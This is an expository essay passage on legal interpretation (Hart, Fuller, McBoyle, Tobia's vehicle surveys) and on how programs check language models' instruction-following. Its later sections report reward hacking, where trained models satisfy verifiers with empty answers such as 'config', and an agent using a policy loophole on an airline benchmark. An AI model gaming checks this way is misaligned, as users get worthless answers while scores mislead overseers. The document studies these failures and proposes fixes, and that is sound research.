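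Fuller suggests that the judge might read "sleep" as something like spreading oneself out on a bench or the floor to spend the night, "or as if to spend the night". This reading catches the right man but is harder to apply. An officer can usually tell whether someone is asleep, but it is less clear whether a traveller who lies down on a bench at midnight with a coat over his legs is there "as if to spend the night". Interpreting a rule by its purpose can therefore make a check more valid but graders less likely to agree.

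Fuller also accuses Hart of assuming that interpretation is about single words, when judges usually have to interpret a sentence or a whole page. Schauer answers that Hart never made that claim. Hart's argument requires only that the language of a rule, taken as a whole, clearly applies to some cases.

### Clear words and bad results

Schauer's main reply is that the memorial is a good example only because a truck *is* a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of using the rule against them. The word "vehicle" must therefore have a meaning that people understand before they ask what the rule is for. In Schauer's view, Fuller showed that following a rule's clear meaning can lead to a bad result, not that the rule has no clear meaning.

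Schauer supports this by pointing out that people constantly understand sentences they have never heard before, from speakers they have never met. They couldn't do so if a sentence's meaning came entirely from the occasion of its use. Schauer says he could understand far more of a New Zealand law on company insolvency, a subject he knows nothing about, than of a French law on free expression, a subject he knows well, because the New Zealand law is in English.

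Schauer admits that the truck is an imperfect example, because some people may say that a truck stops being a vehicle once it is fixed to a pedestal. Fuller's sleeping passenger avoids this problem, since he was clearly asleep. Schauer also discusses real cases of the same kind. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a man killed his grandfather, whose will left him property. The majority and the dissenting judge in the New York court agreed that the words of the law gave him the inheritance, but the majority refused to let him have it.

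In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the literal wording of a federal law that required owners of certain mining claims to file a document "prior to December 31". There was a strong argument that Congress had meant to include the last day of the year, but the court held that a filing on 31 December was late. A computer could have applied the court's reading without error, but a person who thought Congress had made a mistake would still consider the result wrong.

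Schauer thinks it can be reasonable to accept such results, because avoiding them may mean letting judges, officials and police officers change a rule whenever they think they know better, and they may be mistaken. A clear rule also helps the people who have to follow it. Schauer describes a family who arrive for a picnic in a pickup truck, see the sign and turn around, without having to guess what a park keeper will think the rule is for.

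Hart later moved some way towards Fuller's view, accepting in 1983 that a legal system could use a rule's purpose, or the intention behind it, to separate the core from the penumbra. As Schauer reads them, the remaining disagreement is that Fuller thought attention to purpose is a necessary part of law, while Hart thought a legal system could do without it. Schauer thinks courts sometimes follow a rule's words and sometimes depart from them, and that each man neglected part of what courts do.

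If Hart's original view is right, a grader can check core cases from the words of an instruction and needs help only in the penumbra. If Fuller is right, a grader always needs some idea of the purpose, though a very rough idea is enough for a noisy car. Asking the grader separately whether the truck is a vehicle and whether the rule should keep it out narrows the gap between these views. Graders who know English will mostly agree that the truck is a vehicle. Fuller's argument is about the second question, which the word "vehicle" can't settle.

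The same thing happens with a word limit. Suppose the instruction is "Answer in under 200 words", and an answer about a medicine has 206 words because it includes a warning about a dangerous side effect. A program that fails the answer has counted correctly. The instruction's writer would want that result if the answer has to fit on a printed label, but probably not if the limit was only meant to prevent rambling. Better counting wouldn't help, because the writer has to say whether the limit allows exceptions and who may make them.

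### The stolen aeroplane

Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took his example from a real case, *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). McBoyle had taken an aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, knowing it was stolen. A court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of $2,000 under a 1919 law against taking stolen motor vehicles across state lines. The law defined "motor vehicle" to include cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane propels itself and doesn't run on rails, but the definition used the word "vehicle", so the Supreme Court still had to decide whether an aeroplane was one.

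Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the court's opinion, accepted that the word could cover things that travel by air, as it did in the Tariff Act of 1922. But he said that in everyday speech "vehicle" calls up a picture of something moving on land, and that the other items in the list fitted this picture. He also noted that aeroplanes were well known in 1919, yet nobody had mentioned them in the reports or debates in Congress. The court overturned the conviction.

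Aeroplanes were well known when Congress passed the law, so this was not open texture in Waismann's sense. Congress could have dealt with them in a few words, as the Tariff Act of 1930 did when it redefined "vehicle" and expressly excluded aircraft. In the 1920s an aeroplane was a vehicle under one federal law but not under another, and by 1930 it was no longer one under the tariff either. A grader who knew everything about the aeroplane but not which law was in question couldn't have given a verdict.

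Fuller might have expected the opposite decision. Congress presumably wanted to stop thieves from escaping across state lines with stolen property, which they can also do by air. Holmes refused to extend the law to aircraft just because a similar policy seemed to apply, or because Congress would probably have used broader words if it had thought of them.

Besides relying on everyday speech, he also argued that a criminal law should give fair warning, in language that ordinary people understand, of what it will punish. He gave this general purpose of criminal law more weight than the purpose of the particular law before him. Hart's account allows for such reasoning. He said that judges who seem to apply a criminal law mechanically may be choosing the most obvious meaning because they think it fairer to the accused, which is itself a social policy.

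Fair warning gives a judge a reason to decide doubtful cases in favour of the accused. It doesn't show that the cases were clear, and it matters less when nobody faces punishment. For example, if a council is counting the vehicles that use an airfield, no one needs a warning, and the council may well have a reason to include aeroplanes.

### What people call a vehicle

Holmes relied only on his own sense of everyday speech, but Tobia (2020) put the question to other people in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*. American judges often look for the "ordinary meaning" of a law, and they may consult a dictionary or search a *corpus*, a large collection of texts that shows how people use a word. Tobia wanted to know whether these methods lead to the same verdicts that people give when asked directly.

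In his largest test of "vehicle", 201 people recruited online, 232 law students and 96 American judges (of about 700 invited) each classified 25 things. These included a car, a bus, a bicycle, an aeroplane, an ambulance, a toy car, a skateboard, a wooden canoe, an electric wheelchair, a pogo stick and a zip line.

Tobia randomly assigned participants to three conditions. Some answered plain yes-or-no questions such as "Is a car a vehicle?" Others read a dictionary definition of "vehicle", which covered any "means of carrying or transporting something", but Tobia told them that it defined an invented word, "ailac". They then said whether a car was an ailac. The invented word stopped them from relying on what they already knew about vehicles. The remaining participants also judged ailacs, but they saw corpus evidence instead of a definition. It consisted of a list of words that often appear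 near "vehicle", such as "electric" and "motor", and some sentences from the news with "ailac" in place of "vehicle".

The judges, the law students and the public gave very similar answers, although the judges were somewhat more likely to say yes. Most people in each group said that an aeroplane is a vehicle, but each group was divided about the canoe. The judges knew what a canoe is and had long experience of interpreting words, so their disagreement is hard to attribute to ignorance or lack of skill. It is what one would expect if canoes are in Hart's penumbra.

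The answers were only yes or no, however, so they don't show how sure people were. An even split could mean that half the group was certain a canoe is a vehicle and the other half was certain it isn't, or that everyone hesitated and picked an answer because they had to. A survey that also offered "undecided" could distinguish these cases.

Another of Tobia's experiments suggests how Holmes and the aeroplane result, which seem to conflict, could both be right. Tobia asked 82 people to rate ten things from 1 to 7, both on whether each was a *prototypical* vehicle and on whether it was *technically* a vehicle. A penguin, for example, is technically a bird but not a prototypical one like a robin. He then correlated these ratings with the share of people who had called each thing a vehicle in an earlier experiment with 206 participants. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise together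 perfectly.

| How people reached their verdicts | Correlation with "prototypical" ratings | Correlation with "technically" ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Their own understanding of "vehicle" | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| The corpus evidence | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| The dictionary definition | 0.58 | 0.95 |

With only ten things to compare, the exact figures don't mean much, but they fit the idea that people picture a car when they hear "vehicle" and still agree, when asked, that an aeroplane is one. Holmes may have been right about what people picture but wrong to treat it as the limit of the word's everyday meaning. Usage may also have changed between 1931 and 2020.

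People with the dictionary definition tended to include too much, often counting roller skates as vehicles, while people with the corpus evidence tended to include too little. In the experiment with 206 participants, most of those with the corpus evidence rejected bicycles, aeroplanes and golf carts, and only about half accepted a bus. Tobia took people's ordinary judgments as the standard and estimated that each method gave the wrong verdict in 20–35% of cases. For the hardest items, 80–100% of the people using a method were wrong by this standard.

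We can reasonably call somebody wrong for denying that a bus is a vehicle. It is less reasonable to say that about either side of a disagreement over the canoe. If people who know the word "vehicle" well are divided, a small majority on one side doesn't show that the others are mistaken.

Supporters of the corpus method had already noticed that it gives odd results for aeroplanes. In a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, they reported that neither "airplane" nor "bicycle" was among the fifty words most closely associated with "vehicle". They had found a few texts that called a bicycle a vehicle but none that called an aeroplane one, and they asked whether a use of a word can be ordinary if nobody has recorded it. Tobia's survey suggests that it can. A writer who means an aeroplane will probably write "aeroplane", so a corpus may contain few examples of "vehicle" used for one, even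 if every reader would accept that use. Tobia uses the term "Nonappearance Fallacy" for inferring from such a gap that the word doesn't apply. Lee and Mouritsen, who had proposed the method about ten years earlier, reply in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021) that his list of fallacies misstates their views. They also say his criticisms show that the method needs refining.

None of this settles Fuller's question, because Tobia asked what counts as a vehicle, not what the park should keep out. Someone who calls an ambulance a vehicle may still want it let into the park to reach an injured child. One of the 25 items was a Second World War truck turned into a monument. Unlike Fuller's truck, it didn't work, which gives people another reason to doubt that it is a vehicle. Even if everyone had called it a vehicle, the patriots could still have argued for an exception.

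The words around "vehicle" also affect what the rule covers. Tobia suggests that a ban on "any and all vehicles" might reasonably cover bicycles, while a ban on "only cars, trucks, and other vehicles" gives a better argument for excluding them. Holmes reasoned similarly about the list in *McBoyle*. A grader could therefore consistently forbid a bicycle under the first wording and allow it under the second.

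### Asking a language model

A court can't easily run a survey for every disputed word, and some judges have considered asking a language model instead. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024) concerned a contractor who had installed a trampoline in a family's garden. His insurance covered "landscaping", and the court had to consider whether installing the trampoline counted. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote in a separate opinion that language models learn from so much text that they can usefully predict how ordinary people use words.

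Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, object that learning how people use a word is different from being able to describe that use when asked. A five-year-old, for example, can form plurals correctly without knowing what a noun is. Likewise, a model may write about vehicles just as people do and still give a poor answer to "Is a canoe a vehicle?"

Two 2026 studies, one by Purushothama and colleagues and one by Petersen and colleagues, tested whether models' answers about the ordinary meaning of legal terms changed with the wording of the question and whether they matched people's answers. According to Schneider and Anastasopoulos, the leading commercial models were less sensitive to wording than smaller models, and their answers agreed with people's to some extent, but they sometimes gave implausible answers when they had to say yes or no. Schneider worked on both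 studies, so this is not an outside assessment. He and Anastasopoulos conclude that models can't be trusted to settle hard questions of meaning. A judge might use one to suggest arguments for and against a reading, as long as the judge examines them critically.

One of their sample questions shows how easily Fuller's problem can get into such a test. It asks the model to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "landscaping", and then say whether the insurance covers the contractor. An answer of "no" could mean that putting in a trampoline isn't landscaping, or that it is but an insurer wouldn't have to pay for an injury several years later. It would be better to ask separately whether the work is landscaping and whether the insurance covers the contractor, just as one can ask whether the truck is a vehicle without asking whether it may stay in the park.

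A model can be right to change its answer when the wording changes, because some changes of wording also change the meaning. For example, a bicycle may deserve different verdicts under "any and all vehicles" and "cars, trucks, and other vehicles". Answering yes to "Is a canoe a vehicle?" and no to "Does a canoe count as a vehicle?" is harder to defend.

A model that answers yes to both is more consistent, but that doesn't settle whether a canoe is a vehicle. Tobia's judges were divided on that question. If the model answered that a bus is not a vehicle, nearly everyone could tell that it was wrong. To find out whether a model uses "vehicle" as people do, a tester should look at its answers on things like buses separately from its answers on things like canoes, because a single score for agreement with people would mix the two.

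## Instructions that a program can check

A program can check whether an answer contains a comma by looking for the character, and it will give the same result every time. Developers now use many instructions of this kind to test language models, because grading the answers costs almost nothing. Somebody still has to decide exactly what the program should look for, and this is harder when the instruction is about words or sentences.

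### How IFEval works

Many of these tests follow the design of IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone", because the standard behind them is unclear. Human graders are slow and expensive, and an LLM judge can be wrong, so they looked for instructions that need neither. They settled on 25 types in nine groups, including these:

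- Mention a given keyword a given number of times.
- Answer in at most a given number of words.
- Put the whole answer in JSON, a format for structured data.
- Use no commas.
- Finish with an exact phrase.

Most instruction types have blanks to fill in, so one type can produce both "write 450 to 500 words" and "write 350 to 400 words". Each type has its own *verifier*, a programmatic check that uses the values in the blanks and returns true or false.

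Zhou and colleagues then wrote 541 prompts. They added one to three randomly chosen instructions to an ordinary task, such as writing an essay. Random choice can produce impossible combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. They also had a model reword the remaining prompts, then checked and edited each one by hand.

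One sample prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, to be answered with the name, location and year in less than 487 words. The response is "(1) Name: John Gamgee (2) Location: London, England (3) Year: 1876". A verifier that splits the text at the spaces gets 11 pieces and returns true because 11 is less than 487. It checks only the length, so it would also return true if the response named the wrong person.

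An instruction to finish with an exact phrase is harder to check. Suppose an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model writes "P.S. \*\*I do like the cake\*\*", with asterisks that make the text bold on many screens. A verifier that compares the characters returns false, although most people would say the model followed the instruction.

Zhou and colleagues therefore give each response two verdicts. For the *strict* verdict, the verifier checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. For the *loose* verdict, the program also makes altered copies, using three changes:

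1. Remove the asterisks that mark bold and italic text.
2. Delete the first line, which may only be an opening such as "Sure, here it is:".
3. Delete the last line, which may only be a closing such as "Hope it helps."

The program can make or skip each change, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the original. The loose verdict is true if the verifier returns true for at least one of them. The email passes because one version has no asterisks.

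Loose scoring also passes some responses that it should fail. Suppose the limit is 100 words and a response has 104, six of them in the opening line. Deleting that line leaves 98 words, so the response passes, even though the user has to read all 104. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use the loose score only to complement the strict one.

They also count successes in two ways. *Instruction-level accuracy* is the share of all instructions that a model follows, while *prompt-level accuracy* is the share of prompts in which it follows every instruction. If a model gets one prompt with a single instruction and another with three, and breaks one of the three, its instruction-level accuracy is 75% and its prompt-level accuracy is 50%. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% by instruction and 76.9% by prompt under strict scoring, and 85.4% and 79.3% under loose scoring. The prompt-level figure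 is closer to what a user cares about, because someone who asks for a short answer in French has little use for a short answer in English.

### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

Later models do much better on IFEval. Dong, Zhang and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-5 in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025). Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues note in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that even some very small models, with two billion parameters, score above 80%. They suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 instruction types, and that the models had not learned to follow precise instructions in general.

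IFBench tests models on 58 new *constraints*, which are checkable requirements added to a request. One requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. The benchmark's 300 prompts add these constraints to previously unreleased requests from real chatbot users, and people checked that each constraint made sense with its request. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

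Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the familiar constraints. But they also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging, so the gap between the two benchmarks is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks. A person who had never seen either benchmark would probably find it easier to avoid commas than to use only words whose lengths are prime numbers.

One of their training experiments gives better evidence. They trained a model on IFEval's own types of constraint, but with different numbers. For example, the training prompts set limits of 20 to 40 sentences, while the test prompts set limits of 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test's range. The types of constraint were the same, so at least part of the skill depended on familiar numbers. Training on a wider range that included the test numbers worked about as well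 as training on the test range, and often better.

Dong and colleagues found something similar without any training. They varied the word limit in 48 prompts in steps of ten. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" words could make many responses fail, although the second limit is easier to meet.

They also wrote ten related versions of each IFEval prompt and counted a success only if a model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%. Some of that drop would happen even if wording made no difference. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version would pass all ten only about 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its lower score doesn't by itself show that small changes of wording confuse it. The experiment with word limits is more convincing evidence of that.

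The scores below 50% on IFBench are from 2025, and developers have since trained newer models on constraints of this kind. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that IFBench scores vary widely among current models and that models with higher scores tend to give worse answers.

### Decisions inside a simple count

Zhou and colleagues admit that very few instructions are completely verifiable, because there are always edge cases. A word limit has several. Suppose a museum's chatbot must answer in at most ten words, and it writes:

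> Our well-known museum isn't open on Sunday – try mid-week.

Whether this answer passes depends on how the program counts:

| Counting rule | Words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Split at spaces, and ignore a dash that stands alone | 9 | Pass |
| Split at spaces | 10 | Pass |
| Split at spaces and hyphens, and ignore a dash that stands alone | 11 | Fail |
| Count every unbroken run of letters | 12 | Fail |

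Most people would count nine or eleven words, depending on whether they treat "well-known" and "mid-week" as single words. The second rule gives ten because it counts the dash, which has a space on each side, as a word. The last rule gives twelve because it splits "isn't" at the apostrophe into "isn" and "t". All four programs work as intended, and each would always return the same result for the same sentence. But the model receives only the instruction "at most ten words", which doesn't specify the program's counting rule.

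Sentences are harder to count. A reader counts two in "Dr. Lee arrived at 3 p.m. She left at once." A program that ends a sentence at every full stop followed by a space, or at the end of the text, counts three, because it also stops after "Dr." If the developer makes the program ignore the full stops in "Dr." and "p.m.", it counts only one, because the full stop after "p.m." also ends the first sentence. The program needs some understanding of the text to count correctly.

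Some instructions avoid the problem by stating the rule. One IFEval instruction requires a given number of paragraphs separated by lines of three asterisks, so the program only has to count those lines. One of IFBench's copying tasks refers to words by their position and specifies that spaces separate them. Such instructions would seem fussy in everyday use, but they give the model and the program the same rule.

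*LexInstructEval* (2025), a benchmark in English and Chinese, goes further by defining every unit of text in advance. A paragraph is text separated from the next block by at least two line breaks, and an English word is normally whatever stands between two spaces. The benchmark then splits each instruction into three parts: what to look at, how to compare it and what to compare it with. "The response must contain exactly 5 sentences" becomes "the number of sentences", "equals" and "5". In a test on 500 cases, the program's verdicts matched those of human experts 97% of the time. They differed on about 15 cases, even though every instruction in the benchmark had passed a human review for unclear wording.

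Even IFEval's list includes a vague type of instruction, to write "around" a given number of words, so somebody has to choose a tolerance before a program can check it.

#### Other languages

Japanese is normally written without spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces may count a whole paragraph as a few words. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025), which adapted IFEval to French, Spanish and Japanese, dropped the word limit from the Japanese version. Japanese prompts can set a limit in characters instead. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) gives an example from M-IFEval that asks for an answer of at least 600 characters.

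*MaXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) keeps word limits for all 23 of its languages but changes how the program counts words. It counts the pieces between spaces in English or French, and the characters in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The Japanese word for "telephone", *denwa*, has two characters, so it counts as two words. A 100-word limit therefore allows a much shorter answer in Japanese than in English. Korean puts spaces between words, so the program could have counted words there as it does in English. Counting characters is reasonable for any of these languages, but it makes the results hard to compare, since a model may do worse in one language only because the limit is tighter there.

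Keyword checks also depend on what counts as a match. The rules in MaXIFE count "cats" as a use of "cat". If an instruction asks for the word "cat" exactly three times, a response with two uses of "cat" and one of "cats" passes, but it would fail a check for the exact word. Counting "cats" makes sense when the user wants an answer about cats, while an exact match is better for a puzzle in which the exact letters matter.

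Liu and colleagues also give partial credit. If a response exceeds a word limit by a fraction R, it scores 1 − 20R², or zero if that is negative. With a limit of 100 words, a response of 110 words scores 0.8 and one of 120 words scores 0.2. Both responses clearly break the limit, so the scores only reflect how serious Liu and colleagues think each violation is. They resemble the degrees of truth that some philosophers assign to borderline cases, but neither response is a borderline case.

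*MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark with rules for Chinese and English, notes that most tests of this kind still focus on English. Developers who translate one therefore have to review its verifiers as well as its prompts.

An instruction that is easy to check may still be hard for a model to follow. Dussolle and colleagues told models to use the Spanish letter "ñ" an exact number of times, and the eight models they tested scored 0.0% on average. When the prompt ruled out katakana, one of the Japanese scripts, only 14.3% of responses avoided it. Native speakers had chosen these tasks because people find them easy. A faulty verifier could also produce a score of zero, so the paper's published examples of the failures are useful.

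### Training a model to satisfy the verifier

Developers can use a verifier for training as well as testing. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the high-scoring ones. If a response can score high without being good, training may teach the model to write such responses, a problem researchers call *reward hacking*.

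While building IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues used a training prompt that asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The prompt also asked for at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted passages. The trained model wrote the keywords in bold over and over and never solved the problem. Training raised one model's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

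#### What the verifier doesn't measure

Yoon and colleagues first measured two things for current models from several developers. *Constraint satisfaction* is the percentage of IFBench prompts that a model passes under loose scoring. *Response quality* is how well the response answers the underlying request, rated from 1 to 10 and averaged across three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower quality ratings.

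Yoon and colleagues tested whether this could be explained by some models being bad at answering questions. They gave the models the same requests without the constraints, and every model got high ratings. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, most of all for the models with the best constraint scores.

The main example comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Given only the request, the model wrote a full explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The verifier found five numbers and gave full credit, but the judges rated the answer 2.00.

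Constraints can make a good answer harder to write. If each word of a summary has to start with the next letter of the alphabet, the summary will probably be bad, and a lower rating is to be expected. This doesn't excuse a lower rating in the five-number example, because it is easy to write an explanation with five numbers in it.

Zhou and Shbita's "AAA" baseline also got credit without answering anything, but they built it to expose a weakness in the benchmark, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro is a model that people use. The problem also affects comparisons between models, because the company Artificial Analysis, which runs a widely used ranking, measures how well models follow instructions using only IFBench's constraint scores.

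#### The effect of training

Yoon and colleagues tested whether training causes the problem by comparing published versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models, from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. Because OLMo 3's training also included other tasks, this comparison can't show that the verifiers made the answers worse.

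They therefore trained models themselves, in five set-ups: two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without a reasoning step before the answer, and a version of Tülu 3. The training data had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, and the reward was the share of constraints that a response met. On average, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93. Response quality fell in every set-up, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

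In one published example, the prompt asked for definitions of four musical forms in a list, with an unusual marker in place of bullet points. The trained model put the markers in the right places but wrote only the names of the forms. Another prompt asked what a piece of code does and said not to repeat any word more than five times. The trained model answered with the single word "config". The original model's answer had been useful and had already met the constraint, so training only made the answer worse.

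This last example was not unusual. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points when the original model failed a constraint and the trained one passed it, and by 1.26 points even when both passed. It fell most for constraints on word choice, where the trained models' answers also became much shorter, leaving fewer words that could break the rule.

#### A proposed correction

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing part of the reward. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the response. Bayes' rule, a basic rule of probability, gives

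p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The left side is the probability of a response given both the request and the constraint. The denominator, p(c | x), is the same for every response to a given prompt, so only the two factors in the numerator matter for choosing between responses. The verifier stands in for the first factor, p(c | y, x), because it checks whether the response meets the constraint. The second factor, p(y | x), is how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone, and the usual reward leaves it out. "No. 0 1 2 3 4" does well on the first factor but would be a very unlikely answer to the request.

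A language model can estimate the second factor itself, because it assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word, given the text before it. Yoon and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities over the response. The result, the *log-likelihood*, is at most zero, and it is closer to zero for text that is more predictable to the model.

Adding a bonus for high log-likelihood, the obvious solution, led to a different kind of reward hacking. The smallest model learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68 and its answers grew from an average of 485 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,677, while response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

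Their method, CALIF, therefore gives the bonus only within a range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it. The log-likelihood of the first answer sets the lower limit and that of the second sets the upper limit, with both measured against the request alone. Suppose the limits are −1.6 and −1.2, and three responses all meet the prompt's only constraint:

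| Response | Log-likelihood | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A bare list of numbers | −5.0 | 1 |
| A full answer | −1.4 | 1.1 |
| The same phrase many times | −0.7 | 0 |

The bare list keeps the verifier's reward but gets no bonus. The full answer gets a bonus of 0.1, and the repeated phrase loses all its reward because it is more predictable than the original model's natural answer. Even a small bonus can favour the full answer, because the training method compares responses to the same prompt with each other.

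With CALIF, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 34.64 and response quality from 4.51 to 4.59. The gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half the gain from training on the verifier alone. The models also improved on 40 of 45 measures from three other benchmarks, which use rubrics and cover more than format. Training on the verifier alone improved only 14.

Developers could also have another model judge quality during training. Pyatkin and colleagues did something like this with a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. When a response met a constraint, they added a point to its reward if it was a good answer and subtracted half a point if it was a poor one. The IFBench score then rose only to 30%, but the AlpacaEval 2 score stayed at 31.6. Yoon and colleagues tried a similar reward and found that it usually produced higher quality ratings than CALIF but did worse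 on most other measures. CALIF also takes less compute because it needs no second model.

LLM judges gave all of the quality ratings in the study by Yoon and colleagues, and a single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave nearly all of those in the training experiments. It was told to consider depth and creativity as well as accuracy, so it may have marked down some short answers that a user would have liked. The exact size of the fall is therefore uncertain, and the rise from 4.51 to 4.59 is too small to count as an improvement. But "config" clearly doesn't explain a piece of code, whatever the judge's preferences.

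### Checks that reject correct work

A program can also fail work that should pass, which happens often with tests of computer code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a description of a bug in a real software project and runs tests on the model's fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed to solve them. OpenAI found that at least 82 of these problems (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

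Such a test may require something that the task description never mentioned. Suppose the description asks for a way to sort invoices by date, but the test calls a function named "sort_by_due" because the project's programmers used that name. A model that writes a correct function under another name will fail.

OpenAI looked at problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 138 problems it examined are 27.6% of the benchmark's 500, and the 82 flawed ones are 16.4%. The true share may be higher, since the other 362 may also have flawed tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the official repair can pass a test that rejects other correct repairs, so faulty tests may favour models that remember the answers.

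In another audit in 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, had faults. OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so an independent audit would be useful.

Tests of how well models follow a written policy can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic described an example in November 2025, when it announced its model Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark tau2-bench has models act as customer-service agents, and in one task an airline customer wants to change a flight booked in basic economy, the cheapest class. The airline's policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, so the benchmark counts only a refusal as correct. But the policy also lets customers pay to move to a better cabin, where flight changes are allowed. Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight, which the benchmark marked as a failure.

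The policy's wording allowed both steps. Whether the airline would have objected depends on the rule's purpose, as with Fuller's truck. If the airline restricts its cheapest tickets so that people pay more for flexibility, the customer did what the airline wanted. If it wanted to prevent anyone with such a ticket from changing flights, the model had found a loophole. Anthropic notes that finding clever ways around intended limits could count as reward hacking in other settings.

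The benchmark's verdict doesn't help decide between these views, because its authors expected only one correct ending and hadn't thought of the upgrade. A program could instead check each change to the booking against the policy and pass any route the policy permits. If the airline disliked the result, it could rewrite the policy to say that a ticket bought in basic economy keeps its restrictions after an upgrade.

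## Replacing a vague word with a precise definition

A council that bans vehicles from its park can define "vehicle" with a precise test, such as "anything with a motor", and tell its keepers to apply only that test. Any two keepers will then agree that an ordinary bicycle is allowed. They will also agree to turn away an electric wheelchair and let in a horse and cart, so the council has to accept those results or write a longer definition.

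A *precise definition* is an exact test that replaces a vague word during a check. It doesn't change the word's ordinary meaning. For example, a keeper who counts only things with motors as vehicles during a check can still call a cart without a motor a vehicle at home.

### Definitions of "vehicle" in American law

Legislatures often define words, but not always precisely. In 1947, Congress passed a general definition of "vehicle" for federal statutes, which appears in the U.S. Code section *"Vehicle" as including all means of land transportation* (2023). It covers every kind of carriage and any "other artificial contrivance used, or capable of being used", for transport on land. The wording was the same in August 2026.

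Congress's definition covers the bicycle, which carries a rider on land. But a council that adopted it for a park would also have to ban prams, wheelchairs and sledges, which it probably didn't intend. It would have to ban Fuller's war memorial too, since a truck in perfect working order is capable of being used for transport even if nobody intends to drive it. Congress wasn't writing for parks, and a customs officer looking for smuggled goods has good reason to want a definition that includes sledges.

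Other cases stay open because the definition itself contains vague words. A tea tray can carry a child down a snowy hill, but it isn't obvious that this makes it "capable of being used" for transport. It's also unclear whether the phrase covers a truck that has no engine but could run after a week of repairs. And because Congress wrote "includes" rather than "means", a lawyer can argue that the definition is incomplete and that an aeroplane may count as a vehicle, although the words "on land" seem to exclude it.

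*Definition and nonapplication*, a section of the U.S. Code, defines a vehicle for one chapter on railways as "a car, locomotive, tender, or similar vehicle". The phrase "similar vehicle" helps only a reader who already knows what a vehicle is and which similarities matter. The same section exempts trains of standard eight-wheel logging cars if the centre of the coupling is no more than 25 inches above the top of the rail. Two inspectors with a tape measure would agree on whether a coupling was within the 25-inch limit, but they could disagree about whether a new kind of track-repair machine was "similar" to a locomotive.

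### Silverman's program

A programmer who wants a computer to apply the park rule must define words like "similar". Silverman (1993), in *Mind, Machine, and Metaphor*, showed the consequences of this using the park rule and a *rule-and-frame system*, a common design in the artificial intelligence of the time. A frame is a record that describes a kind of thing. A frame for trucks might list wheels, an engine and a typical weight. The rules are if-then statements about the things the frames describe.

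Silverman had to define a lot to get even the simplest results, and the program still failed on Fuller's memorial, a truck on a pedestal, because it had no way to distinguish a statue from an ordinary vehicle. The truck has the wheels, engine and weight of any other truck. A programmer could add a rule that nothing fixed to a pedestal counts as a vehicle. That rule would handle Fuller's example but not a memorial truck standing on the grass, and a rule about memorials would need a definition of "memorial".

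Silverman thinks further definition can somewhat reduce the open texture of the park rule. But he thinks some concepts become definite only when somebody applies them to a particular case, and often only with the help of other vague concepts. He calls the models of law and reasoning behind such programs "brittle". A present-day language model could easily recognise a war memorial, but it would be using its own judgment, and the council wanted a definition so that it wouldn't have to rely on judgment.

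### Errors in both directions

A rule is *over-inclusive* if it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and *under-inclusive* if it misses cases that its purpose gives a reason to cover. If the council wants to protect people on foot, its motor test is over-inclusive because it keeps out the wheelchair, and under-inclusive because it lets in a galloping horse.

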